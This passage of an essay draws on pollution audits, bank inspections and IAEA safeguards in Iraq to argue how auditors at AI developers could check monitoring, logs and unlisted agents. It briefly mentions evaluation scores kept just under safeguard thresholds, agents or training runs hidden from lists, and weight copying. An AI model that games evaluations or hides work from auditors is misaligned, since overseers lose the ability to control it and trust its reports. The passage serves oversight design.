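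A desk reviewer could have found part of the problem in Gujarat without visiting a factory, because the cluster of readings just under the limit was visible in the auditors' own reports. Only the back-checks ruled out the innocent explanation that factories were saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply. A reviewer at an AI developer could look for evaluation scores that keep falling just below the threshold for extra safeguards, although a company that releases a few models a year may not produce enough scores to show a pattern.

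### Surprise inspections of Italian banks

Bank inspections allow a more direct comparison of the two methods, because supervisors already review banks' reports remotely. Italian banks send information on their balance sheets and lending to the central bank, the Bank of Italy, every month. Its inspectors also visit some banks unannounced.

Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied these visits to mutual banks (small local lenders) between 2010 and 2017. In an average year, the Bank of Italy inspected 77 of the 143 eligible banks. A confidential computer ranking and the number of available inspectors determined which ones. The researchers argue that the choice among eligible banks was as good as random, and they found no significant differences between inspected and uninspected banks before the visits.

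Within the first quarter after an inspection, the stock of loans that banks classified as non-performing rose by about 3.6%, and the money they set aside for losses rose by about 3.8%. Banks have a reason to delay recognising losses, because doing so reduces their capital. Some therefore continue lending to a failing firm so that it can keep making its payments.

Inspectors learned more than remote supervisors mainly because they could read documents that banks did not have to submit, including loan applications, approval papers, collateral documents, and emails between the bank and the borrower. At an AI developer, the messages engineers send during an incident are similarly valuable, because staff write them to get the work done, whereas they write a risk report knowing that somebody will judge them by it.

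The Italian figures are weaker evidence of misreporting than those from Gujarat, because nobody independently measured the loans again. Inspectors can force a bank to reclassify a loan, so part of the increase may reflect their strictness. Inspected banks later cut their lending to the reclassified firms by about 66% compared with other eligible banks, but using this to show that the inspectors were right is partly circular, since the researchers identified weak firms by the inspectors' decisions. They also found supporting results using other measures of firm quality, which makes it more likely that the inspectors were right.

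Directors were also more likely to leave after an inspection, and banks hired more staff for their supervision and control units. Total lending fell by about 2.3% and recovered after seven quarters, while credit shifted towards healthier firms.

*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2023) examined two special inspection programmes in Portugal, which also came largely as a surprise. The 2012 programme covered loans to construction and real estate firms, and the 2013 programme covered every sector. According to Passalacqua and colleagues, the inspections also reduced lending to firms that were unlikely to recover.

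Assessing an AI risk is more like assessing a loan than measuring factory dust, because it requires a judgement about the future. But most borrowers repay or default within a few years, so a central bank can eventually learn whether its inspectors judged well. An AI developer can't wait for catastrophes to learn whether its auditors were too strict or too lenient, and will have to rely on smaller events such as near misses.

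Surprise inspections would also be difficult at an AI developer. Inspectors who arrive at a small bank can start with the loan files, but an auditor who wants to rerun an evaluation needs computing power and help from the developer's engineers, who will then know about the test in advance. Checks of logs and access rights are easier to keep secret, provided the auditors already have permission to read the records.

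### On-site inspections and desk reviews of the same risk

In 2021 and 2022 the European Central Bank (ECB) was worried about large banks' loans for offices, shops and other commercial property, and it used both methods to examine them. It sent inspection teams to 22 banks for up to three months each, and supervisors reviewed another 15 in depth from their desks.

Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026), in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, compared each group with 44 large banks that received neither. They measured the coverage ratio, the money a bank has set aside for losses on commercial property loans divided by the value of such loans already in trouble. The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points each activity added to the ratio.

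| Quarters after the start | On-site inspection | Desk review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 19.7 | −3.2 |
| 9 | 15.5 | −4.6 |

For the first two quarters, the desk reviews did about as well as the inspections. By the third quarter, their effect was no longer statistically significant. Their average effect over the whole period was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance, while the average effect of an inspection was 12.1 points.

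However, the timing starts at a different stage for each method. Inspections are timed from when the team began work at the bank. Desk reviews are timed from the third quarter of 2022, which Jo and colleagues describe in one place as the launch of the in-depth phase and in another as the time when banks received their feedback. If the second description is right, the reviewed banks already knew what supervisors wanted when timing began, while the inspected banks were still answering questions, so the table would make desk reviews look faster than they were.

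It is also impossible to tell how much of the lasting effect came from looking at the loans first-hand. Inspections led to an average of 13.5 required or recommended measures per bank, 60% of which supervisors rated high or very high in severity, compared with 5.1 measures and 28% for desk reviews. Desk reviews with equally tough orders might have had a more lasting effect. The ECB also chose banks according to risk rather than at random, so Jo and colleagues present their results as associations, not proof of cause.

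Internal auditors at an AI developer can't order engineers to fix a fault, so even excellent direct testing may, like the ECB's desk reviews, produce a quick improvement that fades once attention moves elsewhere. Directors who want the improvement to last need to set deadlines for managers.

### How long does an inspection stay useful?

The ECB figures show how long banks' changes in behaviour lasted, not how long the inspectors' findings remained accurate. A bank might keep its larger reserves for two years even if half the loans in the inspection report were repaid in that time.

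The effect of the inspections remained statistically significant in most quarters up to the ninth. The estimates then declined, to 3.4 points in quarter 14. Only banks inspected in the first half of 2021 had been observed for that long, so the late estimates are based on few cases, and the effect may have lasted longer than they suggest. The Italian banks adjusted their loan classifications within one quarter, which is evidence that they corrected errors quickly but little evidence of how soon new ones built up.

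Nine quarters is enough time for about seven major models at the release rate mentioned earlier. If auditors persuade a developer to keep its logs for longer or to give someone clear authority to stop a test, the improvement could last beyond all seven, even though the auditors' test results for a particular monitor might be out of date after the first.

### Where checking from a distance worked

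Banks' reports were useful even in Italy, where inspectors found that some of the reports were wrong. Before drawing up its yearly inspection list, the Bank of Italy screened banks with standard tests and excluded about half. Passalacqua and colleagues found that the banks on the list had more bad loans and less capital than the excluded banks. The screening let the central bank send its limited number of inspectors where they were most likely to find problems, although nobody knows what they would have found at the banks they skipped.

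Brazil's central bank uses software to support its supervision. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found that supervisory actions arising from this software led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and to lend less to firms with poor credit. A version of the paper published by the BIS suggests that moral suasion, or pressure from the central bank, was enough to change the banks' behaviour. The corrections resemble those that Italian inspectors obtained, but they don't show how many false reports the software missed.

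Desk reviews also take less staff time per bank than inspections. Jo and colleagues don't calculate the cost of either method, but they describe inspections as very resource-intensive and desk reviews as quick to carry out across many banks. A supervisor who must examine 15 banks quickly might reasonably prefer 15 desk reviews to a few inspections.

Supervisors can compare banks without visiting them because banks report the same figures in the same format every quarter. If one bank sets aside much less for its property loans than similar banks do, supervisors can see the difference in the data. AI developers have no common format for reporting agent incidents, and one company may record an event as a "loss of control" that another would record as a routine error. A large developer could make its own teams report in a standard form. If one team with thousands of agents then recorded no incidents,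 the developer's auditors could ask why and start testing there.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear safeguards in Iraq show what can happen when inspectors test carefully but only where the inspected party has told them to look. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks such promises. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared sites to count and measure the material, and did not report any missing.

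After the Gulf War that year, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors had been visiting the centre for years, but their routine inspections did not cover the buildings where this work took place.

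The earlier inspectors had directly measured the material Iraq declared, to check that its declarations were correct. The problem was that they had done little to establish whether the declarations were complete. The IAEA could in principle have asked for a special inspection of other places, but it did not do so in Iraq before the war, partly because it had no strong evidence of where to look.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can accept. Those that do must declare much more, including certain research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, sometimes two hours, and take environmental samples. Enrichment tends to leave tiny particles behind, so a swab from a wall may reveal undeclared work.

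The wider access also lets the IAEA draw broader conclusions. Where a country has only the older type of agreement, the agency normally limits its conclusion to declared material. It will conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the Additional Protocol is in force, and only after a good deal of further evaluation. Internal auditors could make the same distinction. A board should know whether they found that "the monitor worked on every agent on the safety team's list" or that "the monitor covered every agent in the company", which is a much stronger finding.

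An AI developer's equivalent of the secret buildings would be agents or training runs that aren't on any list. Auditors could ask for the right to open any system at short notice, including systems no team has mentioned. They could also check computing bills and shared servers for traces of unlisted work, much as the IAEA uses swabs to find traces of nuclear material.

Counting material applies less well to AI models. Uranium and plutonium can be weighed, and the IAEA has agreed figures for how much a country would need to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. There is no agreed figure for how much hacking ability makes a model dangerous. An inspector can also detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact, so an auditor has to rely on access records to detect it.
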